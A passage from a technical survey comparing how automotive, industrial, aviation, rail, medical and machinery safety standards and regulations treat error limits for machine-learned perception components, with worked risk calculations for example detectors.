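| 13 | Safety analysis | Find dangerous errors and their causes, and choose countermeasures |
| 14 | Operation | Monitor the system, and approve every changed model again before release |

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, developers respond to failed tests differently than they would under ISO 26262. They estimate the risk of the failure, look for its cause and then decide what to change, which may be the model, its data, the development process or even the safety requirement.

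ISO/PAS 8800 leaves several tasks to the other standards. The vehicle team does the hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or under a more specific document such as ISO/TS 5083. ISO 26262 still covers random hardware failures and ordinary programming errors. If the AI system violates a requirement, or meets it for only some of its inputs, its developers must report this to the vehicle team. For example, if a detector fails in thick fog, the vehicle team might prohibit the car from operating in such fog.

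### A battery estimator with a conventional monitor

The battery study shows how developers can divide a system between the standards. A neural network estimates a battery's state of charge, which is its remaining charge as a share of its capacity. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then release gas into the passenger compartment. In the worst case, the battery goes into thermal runaway, heating itself uncontrollably.

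The design puts a conventional monitor beside the network to block estimates that could cause thermal runaway, based on the battery's voltage and temperature. Engineers can develop this simple monitor to a high integrity level under ISO 26262 and develop the network under ISO/PAS 8800. But the network has no safety requirements only if the monitor can catch every dangerous error. The study checked the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262, such as a constant offset or a stuck value, and found some that the network itself must handle.

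In an experiment, the researchers held single bits of the network's inputs at 0 or 1 and measured how much its estimates changed. Faults in the voltage data changed the estimates most and faults in the temperature data least, even though holding bits at 0 altered the temperature data most. The effect on the estimates therefore could not be predicted from the size of the input error alone.

The experiment tested the network's response to faulty inputs, not its errors when the inputs are correct. It also used data from a discharging battery, although the most serious hazard arises during charging. The researchers compared the estimates with those from undisturbed inputs, not with a limit derived from the hazard. Such a limit would be how far the network can underestimate the charge before the car overcharges the battery.

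### A stop-sign detector

Hawkins goes further towards an error limit. His example is a camera-based detector for traffic signs, and its requirements for stop signs have four levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | At most a certain number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Sign | At most a certain probability of missing each stop sign |
| Image | Correct detection in 95 percent of images with a stop sign within 80 metres |
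| Model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |

This is the right order, but Hawkins gives no figures for the first two levels, so readers cannot check whether 95 percent is enough. As with the taxiway sign, a detector could miss one sign in 20 in every image of that sign and still meet the requirement for images.

The detector is also allowed to report a stop sign in up to 1 percent of images that do not contain one. At ten images a second, that would allow one false detection every ten seconds on average. The rest of the system would have to filter out nearly all of these false detections to keep the vehicle from braking for signs that are not there.

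Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and the position of the boxes into one score, so a good result on one can hide a poor result on another. Hawkins notes that developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all the requirements for images.

Developers need examples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, partly hidden signs and damage. With three or four grades of each, there are 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, which is on average less than one image for each type in each combination. Some combinations cannot occur, and Hawkins fills other gaps with artificial images, partly made by generative AI.

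He wants the detector to recognise stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. In the test, the detector met the required score at haze levels up to 0.5 on an artificial scale. He does not convert that level into metres of visibility or compare the detector's performance with that of human drivers.

### A hands-off driving feature

The study by Abbaspour and colleagues concerns a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car might misidentify an ordinary road beside a motorway as the motorway and offer the feature there. If the driver accepts, the car could leave its lane and hit something.

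In the HARA, they rate this S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, which gives QM, so ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures. Under ISO 21448, which has no exposure rating that could lower the result, the developers still have to assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. In the example, this risk is assumed to be too high.

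They then use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive nine requirements for the module that recognises where the car is. For instance, the module must combine GPS, camera and radar data, and at least five times a second it must calculate its confidence that the car is on a suitable road. If this confidence falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and start slowing the car within 100 milliseconds.

The numerical requirements do not follow from the hazard, and some are hard to reconcile. For example, the module must be right at least 99 percent of the time and wrong at most once in ten hours. It makes five assessments a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so 99 percent accuracy would allow up to 1,800 errors.

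Abbaspour and colleagues give one dangerous event per million kilometres as an example of an acceptable risk. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one error per 1,000 kilometres, so the module would meet the target only if at most one error in 1,000 led to a dangerous event. They do not show this. They propose to measure the risk in tests and tighten the requirements if it is too high, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. By the zero-failure rule, confirming the target directly would take three million kilometres without a dangerous event.

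### From a vehicle hazard to a model's error limit

ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how to get from a hazard to an error limit. Its sections on deriving requirements and choosing metrics and thresholds start from a safety requirement that the vehicle team has already given to the AI system. Werling and colleagues criticise this assumption, arguing that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives the vehicle team a way to produce such a requirement for a level 3 car.

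Salay and colleagues' calculations for the stopped car and Pai's for the taxiway sign show that such a derivation is possible. For its level 3 system, BMW also developed its own method, which estimates the uncertainty of each component from data and uses simulation to calculate the risk for the whole car.

Werling and colleagues give a simplified example with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, where the car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the miss rates at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is about

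(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many. The smaller number is enough only if the detectors are independent. Developers would have to establish that separately, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that doing so takes about as much data as testing the detectors together.

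### Safety cases for the whole vehicle

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe how safe the vehicle must be. Pavlitska and colleagues note that it explicitly covers problems of neural networks, including manipulated inputs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. For a pedestrian detector, developers would have to justify the error limit and the evidence that the detector meets it. This requirement could reveal that the limit lacks a derivation, but the standard does not provide one.

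ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, brings the other ISO documents together for automated driving. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an overarching framework for automation levels 3 and 4 that extends ISO 26262 to cars with no driver to fall back on. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

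Chen and colleagues doubt that standards alone can justify the safety of end-to-end models. They propose a template for safety cases that covers requirements, testing and use on the road. For each stage of development, it addresses people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. Developers must also record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be wrong. For example, if all the rainy recordings came from one city, that would be a defeater for the claim that a detector works in rain.

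### Approval rules

In the European Union and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Manufacturers must show the authority a safety analysis, for which they can use FMEA, fault trees or STPA. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, which member countries scheduled for adoption in 2026, also centres on a safety case.

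The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define criteria for acceptable risk. It gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure but allows other measures. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards.

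None of these rules sets an error limit for a detector. The following calculation uses the European figure and otherwise invented numbers to show what developers have to add:

1. They reserve a tenth of the permitted deaths for missed pedestrians, which leaves 10⁻⁸ per hour.
2. The car encounters a crossing pedestrian every ten hours, so the limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per encounter.
3. One in 20 missed pedestrians dies, so the car may miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ of them, or one in 500,000.

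Developers would then have to divide this limit among the detector, the tracker and any second sensor. The share in the first step is a policy choice, and the other figures need data. Two manufacturers could therefore start from the same European figure and build very different detectors.

Pavlitska and colleagues point to the EU AI Act's requirements for transparency, robustness and human oversight. Most of these do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

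The UN body for vehicle regulations also has a working group on AI, which is writing a reference document rather than a regulation. A July 2026 proposal, archived in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would reorganise the group's draft around common ideas in international standards and practice and define more clearly which uses of AI it covers.

### One standard or several

Werling and colleagues argue for bringing the frameworks closer together. Developers need different measures against faults and poor performance, but much of the other work is the same. Separate standards lead to duplicated work and different terms for similar things, and two teams working separately may both miss some problems. This can happen with the hands-off feature if one team stops its analysis after the QM rating.

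The main argument for separate documents is speed. The first two editions of ISO 26262 appeared seven years apart, and the third will probably take another ten. Ward points out that AI is changing quickly and asks how ISO 26262 can stay aligned with the newer documents. Many companies that use ISO 26262 also make parts without AI, and rules about training data would not help them with those parts.

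ISO has so far kept the documents separate. In February 2026, it marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and on 7 October it registered two parts of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will cover definitions and concepts, and Part 2 will cover general requirements and the life cycle. Later parts can add rules for particular methods such as machine learning. A full standard takes longer to agree on, so this series may lose some of the speed that justified a separate document.

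Work on two supporting technical reports began in June 2026. DIN lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which has worked examples, and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Technical reports give information and do not set requirements.

Separate rules for data, training and testing make sense because good practice is still changing, but the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 does not require developers to use ISO/PAS 8800. A short amendment could require its use for every learned component with a safety requirement, and could allow a justified error limit instead of requiring developers to resolve every error. The method for deriving that limit belongs in ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083, because the limit depends on exposure and the rest of the vehicle.

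| Risk-analysis step | Document | Change needed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | ISO 26262 Part 3, ISO 21448 | Analyse malfunctions and insufficiencies together, including for QM functions | Both in working draft; ISO 26262 still limited to malfunctions |
| Estimating exposure | ISO 26262 Part 3, ISO 21448 | Combine exposure with the error rate in each difficult condition | Both in working draft |
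| Deriving error limits | ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083 | Add a method for dividing the vehicle's acceptable risk among components | ISO 21448 in working draft; ISO/TS 5083 published |
| Developing the software | ISO 26262 Part 6 | Accept a justified error limit for learned components | Under revision since October 2024 |
| Specifying the data | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11 | Turn the specification into a full standard with rules for machine learning | First two parts of ISO 8800 registered in October 2026 |
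| Testing | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 12 | Explain how many independent tests a limit requires | Report on methods and metrics begun in June 2026 |
| Adding safeguards | ISO 26262 Part 9, ISO/PAS 8800, clause 10 | Require evidence of how often learned components fail together | Both under revision |
| Arguing that the vehicle is safe | UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 | Link the detector's error limit to the vehicle's acceptable risk | Both published |

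## Changes to the industrial, aviation, rail and medical standards

The kind of neural network that detects pedestrians for a car can also stop a warehouse truck, warn a pilot or look for disease in a medical image. Each sector has its own rules on how accurate such a network must be and whether a measured error rate counts as evidence. Rail, machinery and car standards are all based partly on IEC 61508, so a change to it can affect several sectors.

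### Technology classes in industry

The 2010 second edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as a technique for correcting faults, in which a program diagnoses an error in a running system and chooses a repair. The standard makes no recommendation about the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers who want to use it anyway must justify their choice to the assessor. The entry does not cover neural networks that detect people, so their developers had neither a clear ban nor a method to follow.

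ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report that sets no requirements, notes that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. Its reasoning starts from how well people understand what the model represents. If a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the outputs, developers can build a transparent and complete model and show that it meets the safety requirements. For many other tasks, no such relationship is known, and the model may be neither transparent nor complete.

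TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. The examples in the last column are illustrations:

| Class | Can developers show safety with the existing standards? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full |
| II | Not entirely, but additional known methods can provide the missing evidence | A person detector with data requirements, statistical tests and a monitor |
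| III | No, and nobody can name a sufficient set of additional methods | A network that keeps retraining itself during use, without limits |

It also defines usage levels, which depend on what the AI does in the system:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make the function's decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make those decisions, as in a diagnostic aid |
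| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can then decide automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, with no such automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it |

The same pedestrian detector can need a full safety argument in one warehouse truck and none in another, because its usage level depends on how the truck uses it. If the truck stops for people only when the detector reports them, the level is A1. If a conventional laser scanner makes the emergency stop and the detector only slows the truck beforehand, the level is C, because a worse detector would make the scanner act more often. If the detector only counts people for the warehouse's statistics and has no connection to the controls, the level is D.

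Its technology class is less clear. Class II fits if data requirements, tests and monitors can together reduce the risk enough, which depends on the SIL. Suppose a truck at level A1 meets someone in its path ten times an hour. At SIL 1, the function may fail dangerously at most once in 10⁵ hours, so it may miss at most one person in a million. By the zero-failure rule, a team would need three million independent encounters without a miss to show this, which 1,000 trucks could collect in 300 hours each. Each truck would need 3,000 hours at SIL 2 and 30,000 at SIL 3. A developer could reasonably argue for class II at SIL 1, but would find it much harder at SIL 3 with the same network and methods.

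### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition adopts these classes under the name "software technology classes". IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 4, adds them to the standard's definitions. Part 1 states what the standard covers, and BSI published the scope of its draft under the same title:

- Class I software falls under the standard.
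- Class II software does too, but its developers must also meet the requirements of another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
- Class III software is missing from the list. A note adds that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class.

The note could mislead buyers. A manufacturer could correctly advertise that a processor meets SIL 2 while running a class III person detector on it. The SIL would indicate how rarely the processor breaks down, but the truck could still fail to detect people.

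The draft of Part 3, on software, is harder to interpret. The scope that BSI published lists classes II and III alongside class I with no separate condition for either, and a note refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440. If both wordings were kept, the supplier of a class III detector could cite Part 3 against an assessor who cited Part 1.

The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had not published the new edition by early December. According to IEC's project entry, the final text still mentions software technology classes, but only to clarify the scope, and leaves the detail to external guidance. The entry does not restate how the standard treats each class. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help to revise the standard, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

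Much therefore depends on TS 22440, which has the same title as TR 5469 and sets requirements on the same subject. DIN describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside functional safety standards. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. According to BSI, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series in a joint working group. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry. If the new IEC 61508 appears before TS 22440, it will refer developers of class II detectors to requirements that are not yet final.

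### A development standard for aviation

ED-324, which SAE International calls ARP6983, keeps aviation's software guidance, DO-178C, and adds a standard for machine-learned components. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared an early list of ED-324's objectives with existing guidance from aviation, cars and industry. Only three of the documents covered more than half of the objectives, which helps explain why the committee did not just adopt one of them.

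The new standard applies to a "machine learning constituent", one or more models together with the data processing they need. Engineers develop the constituent in a sequence shaped like a W. The first V covers the model and its data, and the second covers the conversion into aircraft software or hardware. For the taxiway sign detector, the work would run roughly as follows:

1. The system team gives the constituent its requirements, such as the share of signs it may miss.
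2. The machine-learning team describes the operational design domain, including the airports, weather, light and distances.
3. The team collects images that represent this domain, checks the labels, and separates the images for training, validation and testing.
4. It trains the model and verifies it against the requirements.
5. Software engineers implement the model under DO-178C.
6. The team checks that the version on the aircraft's computer performs as well as the trained one.

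The description of the domain restricts where the aircraft may use the system. In EASA's framework, it also guides the selection, collection and preparation of the data, as Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems*. If the description leaves out snow-covered signs, the team has no reason to collect images of them, and a good test result will not apply to them.

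According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers can do the last check, comparing the converted model with the original, only after they have integrated the converted model into the larger system. Even if they convert every part correctly, the whole constituent could still be less accurate, for example because the camera's images reach the network at a different resolution.

The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised models that stop learning before use, and only up to level C. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first users will probably have to apply the standard without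 them. A later issue is to cover other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries about the timetable because it needs the standard for its own rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to state and demonstrate properties of the model itself, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. These requirements are closer to a numerical error limit than anything in DO-178C.

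### From a safety objective to a model's error rate

EASA's concept paper of 2024 goes furthest in connecting a failure limit with the measurements that machine-learning engineers make. Its method is one suggested approach and has nine steps, which EASA describes in general terms. They resemble Pai's derivation for the sign detector:

1. Describe the inputs, the outputs and the conventional processing around the model.
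2. List the ways in which the constituent can fail.
3. Choose metrics and set first thresholds from the safety objectives.
4. Work out how the metrics translate into a failure probability.
5. Estimate how much worse the model may do on new data, and add a margin.
6. Repeat the translation with the margin included.
7. Calculate how later processing changes the probability.
8. Find the conditions in which errors are unusually common, and deal with them.
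9. Derive the safety requirements.

Suppose the network misses 8 percent of the sign images in its development data, and the team can show that its miss rate on new images is at most 3 percentage points higher. That rate is then at most 11 percent, below the limit of 12.4 percent from Pai's calculation. Step 7 adds the rule that confirms a sign from six detections in twelve images. If the misses are independent, the crew gets no alert for about one sign in 11,000, which is within the limit of one in 5,000.

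As in Pai's calculation, the result assumes that misses are independent. EASA asks developers who duplicate a function to check, for example, that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated, and an applicant should expect to do the same for errors in successive images of one sign. Step 8 can reveal whether misses cluster in glare or snow, if the data include enough of both.

EASA distinguishes epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as too few images of snow, and developers can reduce it with more suitable data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it always remains. Developers must assess how the remaining randomness affects the whole system and, where the safety assessment is numerical, account for it without compromising safety.

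The concept paper also limits the use of redundancy to lower assurance levels. Developers may give separate machine-learning constituents different levels, but they may not lower the level of individual parts within a constituent. A car developer can use ASIL decomposition to split a requirement between two detectors and reduce the level required, but an aircraft developer cannot do this if both detectors are inside one constituent.

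On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which EASA says the human user may be remote or absent. The last addition matters for the sign detector if a later version brakes an aircraft without a pilot on board.

### Rules in Europe and individual approvals in America

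EASA is now turning the guidance in its concept paper into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act and aims to create a framework that other areas of aviation can adopt later.

Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and connect this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the same two stages. When EASA (2026) summarised its recent work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed the first proposal and the new concept paper but no second proposal. Until the framework is connected to the rules for each area, EASA can approve individual systems through special conditions based on the concept paper.

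The FAA has started from individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose the function because it is advisory and needs only level D, so the two sides could work out what evidence to require without much risk. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its accuracy tests. The FAA then recorded the agreed method in an issue paper, a document for questions that existing guidance does not settle.

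This case is weaker evidence for perception than it may appear, because the team can use the conventional calculation to get reference answers for as many inputs as it likes. A sign detector has no such reference, so people have to label images and check that the labels are right. The agreement does show that a regulator can accept a neural network under existing aviation law when the consequences of an error are small.

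### Rail

European railways analyse risk under EN 50126. Signalling keeps trains apart, but the driver watches for people, fallen trees and cars on the track. A driverless train on an open line needs a perception system to do this, and it must detect obstacles from farther away than a car does because trains take longer to stop. At 160 km/h, with emergency braking of 1 m/s², a train needs about 990 metres. At that distance, a standing adult is about seven pixels high in a camera image that has 2,000 rows and covers 30 degrees vertically, which is smaller than many detectors for cars have had to handle.

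Railway engineers can justify a risk by following an accepted code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. None of these is easy for a learned obstacle detector. No established code of practice covers it. The obvious comparison is with a human driver, but that requires measuring how often drivers overlook obstacles. An explicit estimate requires the detector's failure rate.

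European railway law sets design targets for technical systems. A failure that could directly cause an accident with many victims should occur at most once in 10⁹ operating hours, and one that could kill a small number of people at most once in 10⁷. Suppose the second target applies to failing to detect a person, and that once every 1,000 hours a train encounters someone it could still stop for. The detector may then miss at most one person in 10,000. Testing this limit takes 30,000 encounters without a miss, which would require 30 million hours of normal train operation. The limit per encounter is moderate, but real encounters are so rare that the evidence would have to come from staged tests and simulation.

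The targets alone do not allow such a calculation for software, because railway standards apply failure rates only to hardware, as IEC 61508 does. EN 50128, the earlier software standard, also advised against using AI to correct faults. EN 50716 replaced it in 2023, combining it with the standard for software on trains. The current rules still grade development methods by SIL and provide no way to derive an error limit for a trained model. A railway can borrow data requirements from ISO/PAS 8800 or objectives from ED-324, but it would have to persuade the safety authority that they are suitable.

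### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, accommodates error rates more easily. Manufacturers estimate the probability of harm by multiplying the probability that a hazardous situation occurs by the probability that it then leads to harm. They compare the result with criteria they set themselves. If they cannot reduce a risk further, they may weigh it against the medical benefit.

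Take an invented program that looks for bleeding on brain scans before a doctor reads them. Bleeding is present on 2 percent of scans, the program misses 5 percent of these cases, and the doctor then overlooks 10 percent of the cases that the program missed. A bleed goes unnoticed on

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 10⁻⁴ of all scans.

If 30 percent of these patients suffer serious harm, the risk is 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three patients in 100,000. The calculation needs only the program's miss rate from the program itself, so it can include a learned component. The doctor's figure is doubtful, because doctors who come to trust the program may look less carefully at scans it has passed. If they overlooked half of the cases the program missed, the risk would be five times higher.

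The safety classes of IEC 62304 do not depend on how likely the software is to fail. Manufacturers must assume that it will fail, although they may take account of safeguards outside it. Reducing the measured miss rate from 20 percent to 5 percent therefore does not lower the program's class, which determines how rigorous development must be. Manufacturers use the miss rate in the risk estimate under ISO 14971 instead.

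Neither standard explains how to find hazards that come from training data. AAMI 34971, a guide from 2023, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning and discusses poor data, bias, excessive trust in the device, and models that change during use. It helps manufacturers think of ways a model could harm patients, for example because its training set has no scans from children. It does not set a permissible error rate, because that depends on the disease and the alternatives.

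Medical regulators already accept learned devices based on measured accuracy. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. The company aimed to find at least 85 percent of affected patients and correctly clear at least 82.5 percent of the others. In the trial, the device achieved about 87 and 90 percent. It therefore missed roughly one affected patient in eight. That rate would be unacceptable in a car's only pedestrian detector, but many people with diabetes do not get regular eye examinations, so even an imperfect test can find disease that would otherwise go untreated.

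### Machinery and the EU AI Act

Machine manufacturers assess risks under ISO 12100. ISO 13849 then grades each safety function from performance level a to e, partly by its rate of dangerous hardware failures. Software also has to meet process requirements. The 2021 technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 discusses how machine learning affects the risk assessment but sets no requirements.

The new EU Machinery Regulation is stricter than these standards in one respect, because it requires an independent body to assess safety components that have "self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning. Such systems must also keep the machine within its defined task and space and record data about their safety-related decisions. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that a correction moved the date from 14 January.

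It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a person detector that learned from data but no longer changes. The truck's detector needs an independent assessment if the term refers to behaviour that comes from training. It may not need one if the term refers to behaviour that changes after delivery, even though fixed detectors and those that keep changing can both miss a person in dark clothing.

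Article 9 of the EU AI Act adds a general duty for providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify and estimate foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and update the analysis with experience from use. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. The Act does not set the thresholds. It also covers more kinds of harm than most safety standards, since it includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

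*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from the European Union, narrowed which components count as safety components. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger someone. The detector that stops the truck is clearly a safety component, but a component that only plans faster routes around busy aisles probably isn't, unless a wrong route could endanger someone.

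The amendment also postponed the main duties, because the standards companies need to show compliance were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Aviation and rail, like road vehicles, are subject to most of these requirements only through their own legislation.

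The amendment treated machinery the same way. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes the change as a late proposal that was long contentious. The European Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, and the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months, the new regulation's own rules on machine learning will apply to machines without the additional AI requirements.

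### How the sectors compare

A numerical failure rate can enter a safety assessment as a limit on the hardware, as a target for the learned component, or as a measurement that regulators accept as evidence. Every sector sets limits for hardware or for whole functions. They differ in how they treat the learned component:

| Sector | Numerical error rate for a learned component | Main reliance | What is excluded or restricted | Status in early December 2026 |
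|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Allowed under ISO/PAS 8800, if developers justify it | Safety argument for each project | No general exclusion | ISO/PAS 8800 published, full standard in preparation |
| Industry | No agreed way to count it towards a SIL | Development process | Class III software has no SIL in the 2025 draft | Third edition of IEC 61508 past its final vote; TS 22440 in preparation |
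| Aviation | Expected by EASA where the safety assessment is numerical | Development process and measured performance | Levels A and B; models that learn during use | ED-324 and EASA's rules still in draft |
| Rail | No established method | Development process | No specific route for learned perception | EN 50716 published in 2023 |
| Medicine | Used to estimate risk, but not to lower the software class | Risk compared with benefit, and clinical tests | No general exclusion | ISO 14971, IEC 62304 and AAMI 34971 published |
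| Machinery | No established method | Development process, with independent assessment for self-evolving systems | No general exclusion | New regulation applies from 20 January 2027; AI requirements to follow by August 2028 |

If tests show that a detector misses one object in 5,000, a medical manufacturer could put this figure into its risk estimate. An aviation company could use the figure in a fault tree for a minor failure if the company also dealt with clusters of errors. A supplier of industrial trucks could not turn it into a SIL, and a railway would first have to agree with its safety authority on how to use it.

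These differences are partly reasonable. A doctor can often check a result, and a patient may benefit from an imperfect device, whereas a person in front of a truck depends on it to stop. Aviation's ban on levels A and B also reflects how hard it is to test the strictest limits. But the differences do not always match the risk. A warning to a forklift driver and a warning to a taxiing pilot can be equally minor, yet only the aviation developer has a published method for relating the detector's error rate to a safety objective. TS 22440 could give industrial developers such a method by adopting steps like EASA's and requiring tests of whole encounters, not just separate images.
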